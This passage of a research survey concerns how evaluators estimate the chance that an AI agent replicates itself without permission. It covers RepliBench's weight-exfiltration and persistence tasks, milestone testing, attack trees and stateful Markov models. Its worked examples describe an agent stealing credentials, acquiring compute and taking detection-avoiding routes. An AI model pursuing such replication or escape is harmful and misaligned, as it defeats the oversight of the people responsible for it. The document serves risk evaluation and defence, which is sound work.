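Both frameworks were written mostly with human attackers who use AI tools in mind. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland et al., 2025), a suite of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, instead covers an AI that copies itself without permission. It divides this into four domains: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights (the files that make up the model) from where they are stored, installing a copy on other computers, and keeping that copy running for a long time. The domains contain 20 families of tasks, with 86 tasks in all.

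Black and colleagues tested five leading models of the time and judged that none posed a credible threat of replicating itself. The models could rent machines from cloud providers, write programs that spread by themselves and copy out weights from behind simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some companies require of customers, and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten attempts for 15 of the 20 task families, and for 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. Black and colleagues warned that models could soon be able to replicate autonomously if they improved in these weak areas or had human help.

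A score of this kind helps identify which abilities are missing, but it is difficult to turn into a chance of complete replication, because the same scores are consistent with very different chances depending on how many attempts the agent gets at each task. If ten independent attempts give an even chance of at least one success, a single attempt succeeds about 6.7 percent of the time. Suppose an agent faces four such tasks, one from each domain, and its results on them are independent. If it gets ten attempts at each task and keeps what it has already achieved, it completes all four with probability $0.5^4$, or about 6 percent. If it gets one attempt at each, the chance is about 1 in 50,000.

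The parts may also depend on one another. An agent that obtained plenty of money in the first domain might find it easier to keep copies running in the fourth, and a rushed installation might make those copies harder to maintain. Tests that begin each task from a prepared starting point miss these effects because the evaluator decides what the agent starts with. The number of families passed therefore doesn't show whether one agent could complete all four domains in a single run. Some later experiments, such as those of Air and colleagues, join several steps in one run.

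### When multiplying is right

Multiplying a long series of estimates can lead to what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. They argue that an analyst can make almost any outcome look unlikely by dividing the path to it into enough stages. Ten stages with a probability of 0.8 each give a combined probability of about 0.11. People tend to avoid assigning probabilities close to 1, so each extra stage lowers the result whether or not it presents a real obstacle. They also tend to judge later stages as if the earlier ones had not happened, and to forget that other paths may lead to the same outcome.

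Multiplication can be defended on the grounds that the probability of two events both happening always equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. If an analyst splits a stage in two and estimates both halves conditionally, the product stays the same, because the second half becomes more likely once the first has succeeded. This defence seems correct to me, but the conditional probabilities are hard to estimate. The analyst needs the chance that an attacker who has succeeded at every earlier step will succeed at the next one, and may never have observed such an attacker.

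The attack tree that required all four steps of the example contains two of these mistakes. It used D's value for an agent with only its initial compute, which gave 0.012. With the correct conditional value for D, 0.65, the chance that all four steps succeed is $0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.65 \approx 0.078$. The tree also leaves out the case in which the agent fails to obtain extra compute but still succeeds at D on its one attempt, which adds $0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.018$. The total is again 0.096, eight times the first figure.

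A step can become more likely to succeed after an earlier success for two reasons. The attacker may have gained something from the earlier step, such as compute, or the success may show that the attacker was more capable from the beginning than the evaluator knew. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of the second. Suppose a hidden factor decides at the start whether every attempt in an operation will succeed or every attempt will fail, and it is favourable one time in ten. Tests of two separate steps, each on a fresh agent, would find a 10 percent success rate for each. Multiplying these rates gives a 1 percent chance of completing both steps, but the actual chance is 10 percent, because an agent that succeeds at the first is certain to succeed at the second.

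A fixed-attacker model can handle the hidden factor, the attacker's skill, if the analyst treats it as unknown and averages over its possible values. Murray and colleagues do something similar by asking for every estimate at a stated level of AI ability, so that a strong system is strong at every step. Gains during the attack are harder to treat this way, because the attacker's skill at step D is no longer what it was at step A.

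### Checking the product against real runs

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed measuring conditional probabilities directly. The evaluator divides a task into milestones, starts the agent at each one as though it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates. This requires much less testing when success is rare. If an agent passes each of four milestones one time in ten, evaluators would need about 10,000 complete runs on average to see one success, but a few dozen runs at each milestone would give a rough estimate of the overall success rate.

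*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared such estimates with agents' results in complete runs. The study used ten tasks involving logic, mathematics and running code, chosen because each part depends on the one before. Agents built on GPT-4o, or on GPT-3.5-turbo for easier tasks, attempted each task 100 times from start to finish and 100 times from each milestone. To start an agent at a milestone, the researchers continued a run that had passed the previous milestone, so the agent kept whatever that run had produced.

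The product was a good estimate of the true success rate when a complete run counted as a success only if the agent got every milestone right in the prescribed order. The true rate fell outside the 97.5 percent confidence interval for one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the product was consistently too low, and the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten.

The first result shows that multiplication works when the evaluator measures each step from the state that the earlier steps actually left. The second shows how far the product can underestimate success when an agent reaches the goal by skipping milestones or taking them in another order, as an attacker has good reason to do. Underestimates are dangerous when the evaluator wants to show that a system is safe. However, these were ordinary problem-solving tasks in which an agent doesn't collect compute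 or credentials, so the study can't show how large the error would be for an attacker whose capability grows.

The agent's starting point also affects the result. Phuong and colleagues started their agents from a solution a human had written. This gives the agent a clean position it might never have reached by itself, but it also removes anything useful the agent would have picked up on the way, so the evaluation could overestimate or underestimate the agent's ability.

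Højmark and colleagues also examined a second method of Phuong and colleagues, in which a human expert helps the agent by choosing its next action from a list that starts with the agent's most probable action. If the expert chooses action number $i$, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by $1/(i(i+1))$. The factor is therefore at most one half, even at a step where almost any action would do. After ten such steps the estimate can't exceed 1 in 1,024, however easy the task is. The method is an example of the multiple-stage fallacy, and its estimates had little connection with the agents' real success rates.

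### What a failure costs the attacker

Evaluators who test milestones often see no successes. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this a clean sheet and ask how much evaluators can infer from it about an attacker who can keep trying. The answer depends on how much progress the attacker loses when an attempt fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it must pass all $k$ milestones in a row. When each attempt at a milestone has a small chance $p$ of success, the risk over $B$ attempts is about $B p^k$. If the attacker keeps every milestone it has passed, the risk is about $(Bp)^k / k!$. With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the first risk and multiplies the second by about 16.

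They applied this to a published test by Phuong and colleagues, in which Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unaided attempts at each of four milestones. Suppose an evaluator wants to claim with 97.5 percent confidence that the agent has at most a 1 percent chance of completing the task. If failure erases all progress, these results support the claim for an agent that makes up to 169 attempts, or 185 by a more exact numerical calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, they support it for only 10 attempts. Each attempt is one try at one milestone, so 10 attempts allow little more than two tries per milestone.

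Keeping progress gives the model a simple form of state, which records how far the agent has got but not any change in its capability. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that, whatever has happened so far, the chance of passing the next milestone is never higher than it was in the test. They acknowledge that an agent that improves from one attempt to the next can break this assumption, and that they can't check it with the test. For example, an agent might use its first successes to obtain more compute, and then even the limit of ten attempts could be too high.

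### Room for gains in existing frameworks

Evaluators could record an attacker's gains within the established frameworks. ATT&CK's Resource Development tactic covers building or acquiring what an attack needs, and several other tactics also involve gains. An attacker gets credentials through Credential Access, knowledge of the target's network through Discovery, and more rights on a machine through Privilege Escalation. Murray and colleagues point out that tactics need not occur in the order ATT&CK lists them and that an attack may repeat them. In their example, an attacker finds a way to move from one machine to another and can use it again, so the second move is more likely to succeed than the first.

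An analyst could use ATT&CK to describe an AI agent that steals credentials, uses them to obtain compute, and then returns to an earlier tactic with more resources. Murray and colleagues reduced each tactic to a single success or failure to keep the number of estimates manageable. This removed the connections between steps, which they list as future work. They also suggest linking their models so that the result of one attack sets the starting position for the next. In one scenario, criminals steal credentials and sell them to buyers who use them for ransomware.

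The Diamond Model, another framework that security analysts use, describes each event in an intrusion by four connected features: the adversary, its capability, the infrastructure it works from, and the victim. The analyst therefore records the attacker's capability and infrastructure separately for each event. A machine that is the victim in one event can become the attacker's infrastructure in the next, whereas Hutchins and colleagues' kill chain needs a second chain to represent this kind of gain. *Signals in the Noise* uses the Diamond Model to profile its power-seeking agent, and its authors believe this is the first formal application of such a framework to a non-human attacker.

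Security analysts thus already have the vocabulary to describe an attacker whose capability changes. But the catalogue and the diamond are ways of organising observations, and neither contains a rule for calculating how much a stolen credential or an extra machine improves the odds of the next step. Evaluators have to estimate the improvement, or measure it by testing the same step with and without the credential or machine.

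## Adding order, budgets and adaptation to attack trees

A basic attack tree gives each step one value and applies one description of the attacker to the whole diagram. Several groups of researchers have extended the tree so that the attacker can follow an order, react to failure, run out of money, or decide how much to spend on each step. To represent an attacker whose capability grows, the tree in the four-step example would have to let obtaining extra compute (C) raise the chance of success at the final step (D).

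### Order

The sequential AND node (SAND) adds order to an attack tree. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* defines a tree's meaning as a set of graphs, one for each way of reaching the goal. Each arrow in a graph is a basic step. Steps under a SAND node follow one another, while steps under an ordinary AND node run side by side between the same two points. In the paper's example, an attacker can take full control of a server through three steps in a row or two steps in either order, so the tree's meaning is a set of two graphs.

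Order matters most for time. Suppose A, B and D take two days, three days and one day. An attacker who could work on all three at once would need three days, but doing them in order, as SAND(A, B, D) requires, takes six. The chance of success is 0.03 either way. The analyst can make the value of D conditional on success at A and B, because the agent never reaches D without them. The agent can reach D with or without the extra compute, but the SAND tree has only one value of D for both cases.

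### Reacting to success and failure

Jürgenson and Willemson, in *Serial Model for Attack Tree Computations*, let the attacker's behaviour depend on how earlier steps turned out. In the older "parallel" model, the attacker launches all its chosen steps at once and pays for all of them. In the serial model, it fixes an order in advance and tries the steps one at a time. It skips any step that can no longer affect the goal, and stops once the goal is certain to succeed or fail. For an order $\alpha$, its expected profit is

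$$\text{Outcome}_\alpha = p \cdot \text{Gains} - \sum_i p_{\alpha,i} \cdot \text{Expenses}_i$$

where $p$ is the chance of reaching the goal, Gains is what the goal is worth to the attacker, Expenses$_i$ is the expected cost of step $i$ including penalties, and $p_{\alpha,i}$ is the chance that the attacker gets as far as trying step $i$.

Jürgenson and Willemson prove that a serial attacker never does worse than a parallel one, and does strictly better if every step costs something. If A, B and D cost one unit each, the parallel attacker pays 3. The serial attacker always pays for A, pays for B with probability 0.6 and pays for D with probability 0.3, for an average of 1.9. A goal worth 80 units brings in $0.03 \times 80 = 2.4$ on average, so only the serial attacker makes a profit.

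All of this improvement comes from lower expenses. The chance of reaching the goal is the same in every order and in the parallel model, because each step keeps its own fixed probability. Under the skipping rule, the serial attacker also never attempts C where C is optional, because its result never decides whether the attacker reaches the goal.

Jürgenson and Willemson also considered a fully adaptive attacker, who chooses each step freely based on earlier results, but judged it too complicated to analyse with the methods of the time. *Adversarial Formal Semantics of Attack Trees and Related Problems* (Brihaye, Pinchinat and Terefenko, 2022) studies an attacker who adapts to a defender. In its example, a thief wants to enter a building with two doors and a guard who can watch only one at a time. The thief has no guaranteed way through either particular door, because the guard may stay there,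 but can always get in by waiting until the guard has chosen a door and then taking the other one. The OR node over the two doors is therefore guaranteed to succeed although neither of its children is, which the usual bottom-up rule doesn't allow.

This adaptation makes the analysis harder. Brihaye and colleagues prove that deciding whether a tree has any successful attack is NP-complete if the attacker needs only a favourable course of events. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder, if the attacker needs a strategy that works whatever the defender does. The paper's model represents gains, such as the thief's possession of a key, in a separate graph of possible situations over which the tree is interpreted, and this graph has no probabilities.

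### Several attackers for one tree

Ingoldsby's pruning already applies one tree to attackers of different means. Lenin, Willemson and Sari's *Attacker profiling in quantitative security assessment based on attack trees* makes the attacker's description a separate, reusable part of the model. A profile lists a budget, a skill level and the time available, while each leaf lists a cost, a difficulty and a minimum time. Their program first deletes steps that exceed the profile's limits, then rejects whole attacks whose total cost exceeds the budget.

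Rating the attacker and the system separately lets the analyst update each rating independently when circumstances change. Pieters, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, in *TRESPASS*, give the example of a step with a 0.2 chance of success, estimated for an amateur attacker. If the attacker is now a national security agency and the defenders have since patched the system, the analyst can't tell how to update the 0.2, because it combines facts about the attacker with facts about the system.

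Pieters and colleagues also compare the all-or-nothing test with a smoother rule. For an attacker with skill $\beta$ and a step of difficulty $\delta$, the chance of success is

$$P = \frac{e^{\beta - \delta}}{1 + e^{\beta - \delta}}$$

which equals 0.5 when skill and difficulty are the same. In their example, an attacker with skill 1 can take one route with two steps, whose chances are 0.5 and 0.62, or crack a password with a chance of 0.38. The all-or-nothing test deletes the password route as too difficult. The smoother rule makes it the attacker's best option, because the two-step route succeeds with probability only $0.5 \times 0.62 = 0.31$.

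An analyst could run the four-step example with two profiles, one for an agent at level 3 and one for an agent at level 4. Pruning shows that only the level 4 agent can reach the goal. But neither run includes the event that raises the agent from level 3 to level 4, or its 0.4 chance of happening. The analyst would have to know from elsewhere that this may happen before the agent reaches D.

### Budgets that shrink

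An attacker that pays for each attempt has less money for the next one. Lenin's doctoral thesis, *Reliable and Efficient Determination of the Likelihood of Rational Attacks* (2015), adds this constraint to attack trees in a chapter based on joint work with Ahto Buldas. It treats the attack as a game with state $\langle F, \lambda \rangle$, where $F$ is the part of the goal that the attacker still has to achieve and $\lambda$ is the money it has left. Each attempt at step $x$ lowers $\lambda$ by its cost $C_x$. A successful attempt also simplifies $F$, while a failed one leaves $F$ unchanged and the attacker may try again.

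This model is stateful in a limited way, and the attacker's best move depends on the state. In one of Lenin's examples, either of two steps is enough to win €30. One costs €2 and succeeds 30 percent of the time; the other costs €3 and succeeds 48 percent of the time. An attacker with €3 should try the more expensive step. With €4, it should plan two attempts at the cheaper step, which together succeed 51 percent of the time. With €5, it should start with the more expensive step.

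For a single step, the chance of success within the budget is $1 - (1 - p)^{\lfloor \lambda / C_x \rfloor}$, where $\lfloor \lambda / C_x \rfloor$ is the number of attempts the budget allows. If an attempt at D uses one unit of the budget, a budget of 1 gives a chance of 0.1 and a budget of 10 gives 0.651. Extra compute in the four-step example therefore has the same effect as a larger budget. But in Lenin's game every move lowers the budget, whether it succeeds or fails, so the agent can't use C to raise it.

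An analyst could add a move that increases $\lambda$ by more than it costs, but Lenin's procedure for finding the attacker's best strategy might then never finish. The procedure works through smaller and smaller budgets until the attacker can't afford any step, and the budgets need not get smaller if a move adds money overall.

Lenin doubts that limited budgets are worth modelling. He finds that for a single step, or a choice between two, a budget limit doesn't change whether an attack is profitable, as long as the attacker can afford an attempt. It can matter when the attacker needs to complete two steps. If each costs €2 and succeeds 30 percent of the time, an attacker with unlimited money profits from any prize above €13.33, while one who can afford only two attempts needs a prize above €28.89. Lenin calculates that with enough money for nine attempts, the difference is little more than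 €1, and analysts can rarely value a prize that precisely. He prefers to assume unlimited money and attempts, which gives an upper limit on the attacker's profit and at worst leads the defender to spend too much.

Lenin's argument is weaker when the question is how likely an attack is to succeed. The budget changes the result for D from 0.1 to 0.651, a difference too large for an evaluator to ignore. Assuming unlimited attempts safely covers gains that give the attacker more attempts, because no number of attempts can exceed that assumption. It doesn't cover a gain that makes each attempt more likely to succeed, such as a better tool, because $p$ stays at the value the analyst set.

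### Fixed skill and variable investment

Pieters and Davarynejad (2015), in *Calculating Adversarial Risk from Attack Trees*, let the chance of success at a step depend on how much the attacker invests in it. They divide the attacker's capability into skill, which stays constant throughout the attack, and investment, which the attacker chooses. Each leaf then holds a function $f(i)$, the chance of success for an investment of $i$ at the given skill. At an AND node with two children, an attacker with $j$ units in total achieves

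$$f(j) = \max_{0 \le k \le j} \; f_1(k) \cdot f_2(j - k)$$

where $k$ is the amount spent on the first child and the rest goes to the second. The calculation therefore also finds the best way to divide the money. For D, the function could be $f(i) = 1 - 0.9^i$, with one attempt per unit invested. The agent's skill is the 0.1 for each attempt, and extra compute is a larger $i$.

In one simulation by Pieters and Davarynejad, an attacker can steal a laptop or break in remotely to obtain secret data. With less than 56 units to invest, the attacker's best choice is not to attack, because the chance of success is too low to justify the expense. They then give this attacker an income of one unit per unit of time. The attacker saves until an attack would bring the highest average gain per unit of time, attacks, and starts saving again from zero.

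The budget thus refills at the same rate whatever the attacker has done, so a successful theft doesn't increase the budget for the next attack. In the model, all the steps of an attack take place at the same time, so the attacker divides its resources before it knows the result of any step, and compute obtained at C would come too late to be invested in D. Pieters and Davarynejad don't model an attacker who tries one branch and bases further investment on the result, and leave this for later work.

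### A new tree for each date

An analyst can also let the tree itself change, but only between one date and the next. In *Attack-tree series*, Gadyatskaya and Mauw define a sequence of trees, one for each point in time. Steps may appear, disappear or get new values, and a leaf may grow into a subtree when the analyst learns more about it. To keep the trees comparable, all of them must have the same root, a node that appears in two trees must have the same parent in both, and an AND node may not become an OR node.

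Gadyatskaya and Mauw tried this on a tree of 20 nodes for fraud at cash machines, with industry data for 2010 to 2015 that covered five of the nodes. Each node's colour shows how much its risk (probability times average loss) changed from the year before. In 2013, card skimming accounted for most of the risk, but its risk had hardly changed, while the risk from transaction reversal had risen sharply. They acknowledge that the colours can mislead, because transaction reversal is rare and its figures jump from year to year.

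A series of trees can record how a threat has developed, so it would suit the three intrusion attempts that Hutchins and colleagues describe, with one tree each for December, March and June. It is less suitable for gains within one operation, because it can't branch on what might happen. Suppose the agent attempts C on Monday and D on Tuesday. Tuesday's tree should give D the value 0.651 if the agent obtained the compute and 0.1 if it didn't, but the series has only one tree for Tuesday.

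### Copying leaves to imitate state

The analyst can supply the missing branches inside a single tree with the split of D into two leaves mentioned earlier.

Part of this operation leaves the tree's meaning unchanged. As *Automated generation of attack trees with optimal shape and labelling* (2023) points out, trees of different shape may represent the same attack scenario. Among the equivalences in *An Intuitionistic Linear Logical Semantics of SAND Attack Trees* (2018) is

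$$\text{SAND}(X, \text{OR}(Y, Z)) \approx \text{OR}(\text{SAND}(X, Y), \text{SAND}(X, Z))$$

where $X$ appears once on the left and twice on the right. The same holds when the choice comes first and $X$ follows it, because both trees then stand for the same set of graphs. The agent either skips C or completes it, and then attempts D, so the analyst may draw a separate D after each alternative.

So far the two copies are the same basic step with the same value. The tree begins to imitate state when the analyst gives them different names and values. $D_0$ is the final step without extra compute, and $D_1$ is the final step with it. The unfolded tree is OR(SAND(A, B, $D_0$), SAND(A, B, C, $D_1$)).

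| Attack in the unfolded tree | Probability | Required skill |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, $D_0$ | $0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.03$ | 4 |
| A, B, C, $D_1$ | $0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.651 = 0.078$ | 3 |

The best single attack now includes C and has probability 0.078, compared with at most 0.03 in the trees with one D. Extra compute raises the agent from level 3 to level 4, but the tree holds the attacker's level fixed, so the analyst enters the gain as a final step that is one level easier. This also changes the result of pruning, because an attacker at level 3 can now reach the goal.

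This is still below the full chance of 0.096, because the rule that picks the best attack leaves out the case where the agent fails at C but still succeeds at D. Treating all the leaves as independent and letting the agent try every route gives 0.100, which is slightly too high because an agent with extra compute then gets ten attempts at $D_1$ and one more at $D_0$. To get 0.096, the analyst has to add a leaf for failure at C, with probability 0.6, to the branch with $D_0$. Failure is an odd thing to list among an attacker's steps, but this leaf makes the two branches mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added.

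### What the copies cost

If a step depends on $n$ gains, each of which the attacker either has or lacks, the tree may need $2^n$ copies of that step's leaf, or 1,024 copies for ten gains. The number is higher if a gain comes in several sizes, such as a little compute or a lot.

Unfolding can also bring back the problem of shared steps. Suppose extra compute helped with two required steps, D and E. Each would have a version that needs C, and the tree would contain AND(OR($D_0$, SAND(C, $D_1$)), OR($E_0$, SAND(C, $E_1$))). C now appears in both branches, so the upward calculation counts it twice. Lenin shows that the exact expenses of the cheapest attack can be found by trying every combination of the shared steps, which takes $2^m$ passes over a tree with $m$ shared steps. Gains that help with many steps are the most useful to an attacker, and they also make the unfolded tree hardest to calculate.

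A stateful model and the unfolded tree need the same two numbers for D, its chance of success without extra compute (0.1) and with it (0.651). An ordinary leaf holds only one value, so an analyst can complete a tree without considering how compute affects D. A notation with a value for each step in each state requires the analyst to consider that effect. When an attack has a limited number of steps and of possible results at each step, much of the difference between attack trees and stateful models is therefore in what the analyst has to write down. An analyst who already knows which gains matter can include them in a tree.

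### Loops

Attack trees with sequential conjunction cannot represent a loop that has no fixed number of rounds. For example, an agent might use credentials to obtain compute, use the compute to find more credentials, and repeat this for as long as it succeeds. In *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction*, each tree represents a finite set of finite, acyclic graphs. Each number of rounds requires a different graph, so no finite tree can cover every possible number.

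When an attacker repeats a failed step and nothing else has changed, the analyst can put all the attempts into one leaf, as with the ten attempts at D. Lenin does much the same for attackers with unlimited money, since a failed attempt leaves them in the same position. Loops are difficult to handle when each round leaves the attacker with more than it had before.

Even then, a tree that stops after a few rounds may be good enough. Suppose the agent can repeat C until it first fails, with a 0.4 chance of success each time, and each success adds nine attempts at D. Summing the cases gives a total chance of success of 0.096 if the agent can succeed at C at most once, 0.106 if at most twice, and 0.108 if at most three times. With no limit, the total is still 0.108 to three decimal places, because long runs of success are rare and add little to the agent's chances.

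The approximation works only if the chance of another round stays well below 1. If each round made the next more likely, or if the agent started several copies of itself, each running its own loop, the later rounds could matter more than the early ones. The analyst would then have to choose how many rounds to draw before knowing how fast the attacker grows.

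## Models that record what the attacker has gained

An analyst who copies leaves to imitate changes in the attacker records the attacker's gains by hand, whereas a stateful model includes them in the calculation. For such a model, the analyst lists what the attacker might hold, what each step requires and what each step yields, then works out which holdings the attacker can reach and how likely it is to do so.

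### States, actions and transitions

Khakpour and Parker (2022), in *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis*, define such a model for attacks on computer networks. With small changes to their notation, it consists of:

- a set of states $S$, with a starting state $s_0$, where each state assigns a value to every variable the analyst tracks;
- a set of actions, which are the steps the attacker can attempt;
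- a precondition for each action, which a state must satisfy before the attacker can attempt it;
- the effects of each action, which are the changes it can make to the variables;
- a transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

In the four-step example, the variables record which of an outside machine, credentials and extra compute the agent has, whether it has tried to obtain compute, and whether the operation has ended. The precondition for obtaining credentials (B) is an outside machine. The effect of trying is that the agent gains credentials with probability 0.5, and otherwise the operation ends. The final step (D) requires a machine and credentials, and it succeeds with probability 0.1 without extra compute and 0.651 with it.

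The transition probabilities may depend on the current state but not on how the attacker arrived there. This property makes the model a Markov model, or a Markov decision process if someone chooses the actions. The state must therefore include everything about the attacker's past that affects later steps. Ten attempts at D can be treated as one action with a 0.651 chance of success only because the attempts are independent. If an early failure made later failures more likely, the state would also have to record how many attempts had failed.

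### Attack graphs and the monotonicity assumption

Network security researchers have built models of this kind, called attack graphs, since the 1990s. *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, by Phillips and Swiler, describes an early one that finds the routes through a network that give an attacker a high chance of success or require little effort. Khakpour and Parker point out that attack graphs have a practical advantage over attack trees, because a program can generate a graph from a network scan and a list of known weaknesses, while analysts usually draw trees at least partly by hand.

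*Graph Models for Cybersecurity* (Wachter, 2023) reviews 70 graph models and describes two main designs. In a state-enumeration graph, each node is a complete state of the network, and each arrow is a step that changes it. In a dependency graph, each node is a single condition, such as "the attacker has an account on machine 2", and the arrows show which conditions lead to which others. Wachter calls dependency graphs stateless because no node describes the whole system. They can still support a stateful model in the sense used here, because the set of conditions the attacker has met so far is a record of what it has gained.

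State-enumeration graphs grow very quickly. Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (2002), cite a test with five machines and eight types of exploit. A model checker, a program that searches the states a system can reach, ran for two hours and produced a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 arrows. The state consisted of 229 yes-or-no facts, and Ammann and colleagues needed at most 229 nodes to represent the same problem, one for each fact.

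They did this by assuming monotonicity, meaning that nothing the attacker does interferes with its ability to do anything else. Once the attacker has met a precondition, it stays met, and no step may require the attacker to lack something. The attacker therefore never has to undo a step or choose between two gains, and the order in which it makes its gains doesn't affect what it can eventually reach.

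Some real attacks break this assumption. In one of Ammann and colleagues' examples, an attacker relays traffic through an intermediate machine and uses up a free port there, leaving it unavailable for a second relay. They argue that a clever attacker can often manage with one port by switching back and forth, and that treating the step as monotonic is accurate enough. A laboratory at their university had spent more than a year encoding exploits from training sessions for penetration testers and had found none that fit the assumption worse than examples like this one, though they caution that this experience is no guarantee.

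*Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* is more critical, arguing that models based on monotonicity cannot represent real-world situations. It proposes describing each attack as a rule for moving between states, an approach meant to be more expressive than monotonic models and faster than model checkers. The dispute matters less for gains that are hard to take back, such as knowledge of a network's layout, than for money or a password that an administrator can change.

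### Adding gains until nothing changes

With monotonicity, a simple procedure finds everything the attacker can reach. Let $S_0$ be the set of things the attacker holds at the start. In each round, the analyst finds every step whose preconditions are all in the current set and adds the effects of those steps:

$$S_{n+1} = S_n \cup \bigcup_{a \,:\, \text{pre}(a) \subseteq S_n} \text{eff}(a)$$

The procedure stops when a round adds nothing. The final set is the closure of $S_0$, and the attacker can reach its goal if the closure contains it. Every round except the last adds at least one item, so the number of rounds is at most one more than the number of items. Ammann and colleagues show that the running time of their version grows at most in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the number of items, whereas the number of possible states doubles with each extra item.

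In the four-step example, the closure uses the difficulty levels. At level 3 the agent can manage every step except D, and succeeding at C raises the agent to level 4.

| Round | What the agent holds | Step that opens | What the round adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 3 | A | Outside machine |
| 2 | Level 3, machine | B | Credentials |
| 3 | Level 3, machine, credentials | C | Extra compute, level 4 |
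| 4 | Level 4, machine, credentials, compute | D | The goal |

The pruned attack tree gave the opposite result for the same agent, steps and ratings, because pruning compares D with $S_0$, while the closure compares it with what the agent holds by the fourth round. If C had also had difficulty 4, the procedure would have stopped at the credentials, and both methods would have shown that the agent can't reach the goal.

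The closure counts every step the agent can attempt as a success, so a positive verdict means only that a route exists and does not reflect the 0.4 chance of success at C. A negative verdict is stronger, because if the goal is not in the closure, no sequence of the listed steps leads to it, even for an attacker that never fails. This remains true if the attacker can lose its gains, as long as no step requires the absence of something, because a loss can then only remove options. The verdict still depends on the analyst having listed every step and gain, and on the ratings being right.

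Ammann and colleagues also search backwards from the goal to find which steps matter. Their worked example has an attacker outside a firewall and two machines behind it, and the goal is full control of the second machine. The network has 60 possible conditions and 30 possible steps, but only 8 conditions and 8 steps are relevant to the goal. The steps combine into three minimal attacks. The shortest goes straight to the second machine in three steps, and an intrusion detection system at the firewall can detect it. Another takes four steps because the attacker gains control of the first machine and then works from there, where the system can't detect the activity.

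An attacker that wants to stay hidden therefore has a reason to prefer a longer attack. Ammann and colleagues mark which attacks are detectable, but their model omits the consequences of being caught. The analyst needs probabilities to include them.

### Attackers who learn

An attacker's knowledge is harder to list than their access. In the early 1990s, researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and City University in London studied it by letting students attack a working computer system. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes the pilot, which the researchers believed to be the first experiment of its kind. The target was 22 workstations with one shared file server, which other people kept using as normal. The researchers planted no weaknesses. They wanted 10 to 15 attackers and recruited final-year computer engineering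 students who were particularly interested in computers and had ordinary accounts on the system.

Olovsson and colleagues wanted to measure security the way engineers measure reliability, as the chance that a system survives for a given time. They decided that time was the wrong variable, because a system's resistance can't be measured while nobody is attacking it. They proposed effort instead, a single quantity that would combine the attacker's education, skill and experience with the time and money spent. They had no obvious way to include expertise in this quantity, so they chose attackers of similar expertise.

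They also expected attackers to benefit between breaches by gradually learning about the system. Some of this learning is legal, since a user who explores the system within the rules may find something useful for a later attack. A security model would therefore have to track rewards that arrive both in jumps and continuously.

From such experiments, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, hypothesized that an attack goes through three phases. In the learning phase, the attacker's chance of success is small, and a companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes breaches in this phase to luck. The chance is considerably higher in the standard attack phase. It is small again in the innovative attack phase, presumably because the attacker has used up the known methods and has to invent new ones.

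The phase is a simple kind of state that changes the attacker's chance of success. An attacker who has learned more may still succeed less often once the easy attacks are gone, so an analyst who assumes that success rates must rise as the attacker learns would miss the last phase.

Within the standard phase, Jonsson and Olovsson found that breaches were statistically equivalent and that the times between them followed an exponential distribution. The chance of a breach within time $t$ is then

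$$P(T \le t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ is the average number of breaches per unit of time. Under this formula, an attacker is as likely to succeed in the next hour whether it has just started or has already been working for ten hours. If each breach had made the next one easier, the times between breaches would have tended to shrink.

This is evidence against assuming that every gain speeds an attacker up. But it comes from students, and the pilot's attackers started with accounts on the system, so they already had some of the access that an outsider would gain from a first breach. An AI agent can also gain in a way that a student can't, by using stolen compute to run more copies of itself. The finding was useful to modellers mainly because standard Markov models require exponentially distributed times.

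### Measuring security as effort

*Experimenting with Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, by Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche (1999), applies a Markov model to the privileges of users on a computer system. Each node of their graph is a set of privileges, and each arrow is a way for someone with one set to obtain another. The analyst gives each arrow a rate $\lambda$, the rate of success per unit of effort, and calculates the mean effort to security failure (METF), the average effort an attacker needs to reach its target. From state $i$, this is

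$$M_i = \frac{1}{\Lambda_i} + \sum_j \frac{\lambda_{ij}}{\Lambda_i} M_j, \qquad \Lambda_i = \sum_j \lambda_{ij}$$

The first term is the average effort until one of the options succeeds. The second adds the effort still needed after that, weighted by each option's chance of succeeding first.

Suppose the agent in the example already has credentials. Using rates that are also invented, work on D succeeds at a rate of 0.1 per day without extra compute and 1 per day with it, and work on C, which provides the compute, succeeds at a rate of 0.4 per day. An agent that only works on D needs 10 days on average. If it can pursue both at full speed, the first success comes after $1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 2$ days on average. With probability 0.8 this is C, after which D takes one more day on average, so the expected total is $2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.8$ days. The model therefore captures the benefit of a step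 that the goal doesn't strictly require.

The answer also depends on what the attacker remembers. Ortalo and colleagues compare two extremes: an attacker with total memory, which can return to any option it has seen, and a memoryless attacker, which considers only the options that its newest privileges open. Suppose C is not available, and the agent can instead reach a side machine at a rate of 0.1 per day, from which the goal takes 50 days on average. A memoryless agent needs $5 + 0.5 \times 50 = 30$ days, compared with 10 days if the side machine didn't exist. An agent with total memory can keep working on D from the side machine and needs about $5 + 0.5 \times 8.3 = 9.2$ days. The new weakness makes the system look safer only because the memoryless agent forgets what it could do before. Assuming total memory avoids this problem but can make the calculation too complex to complete.

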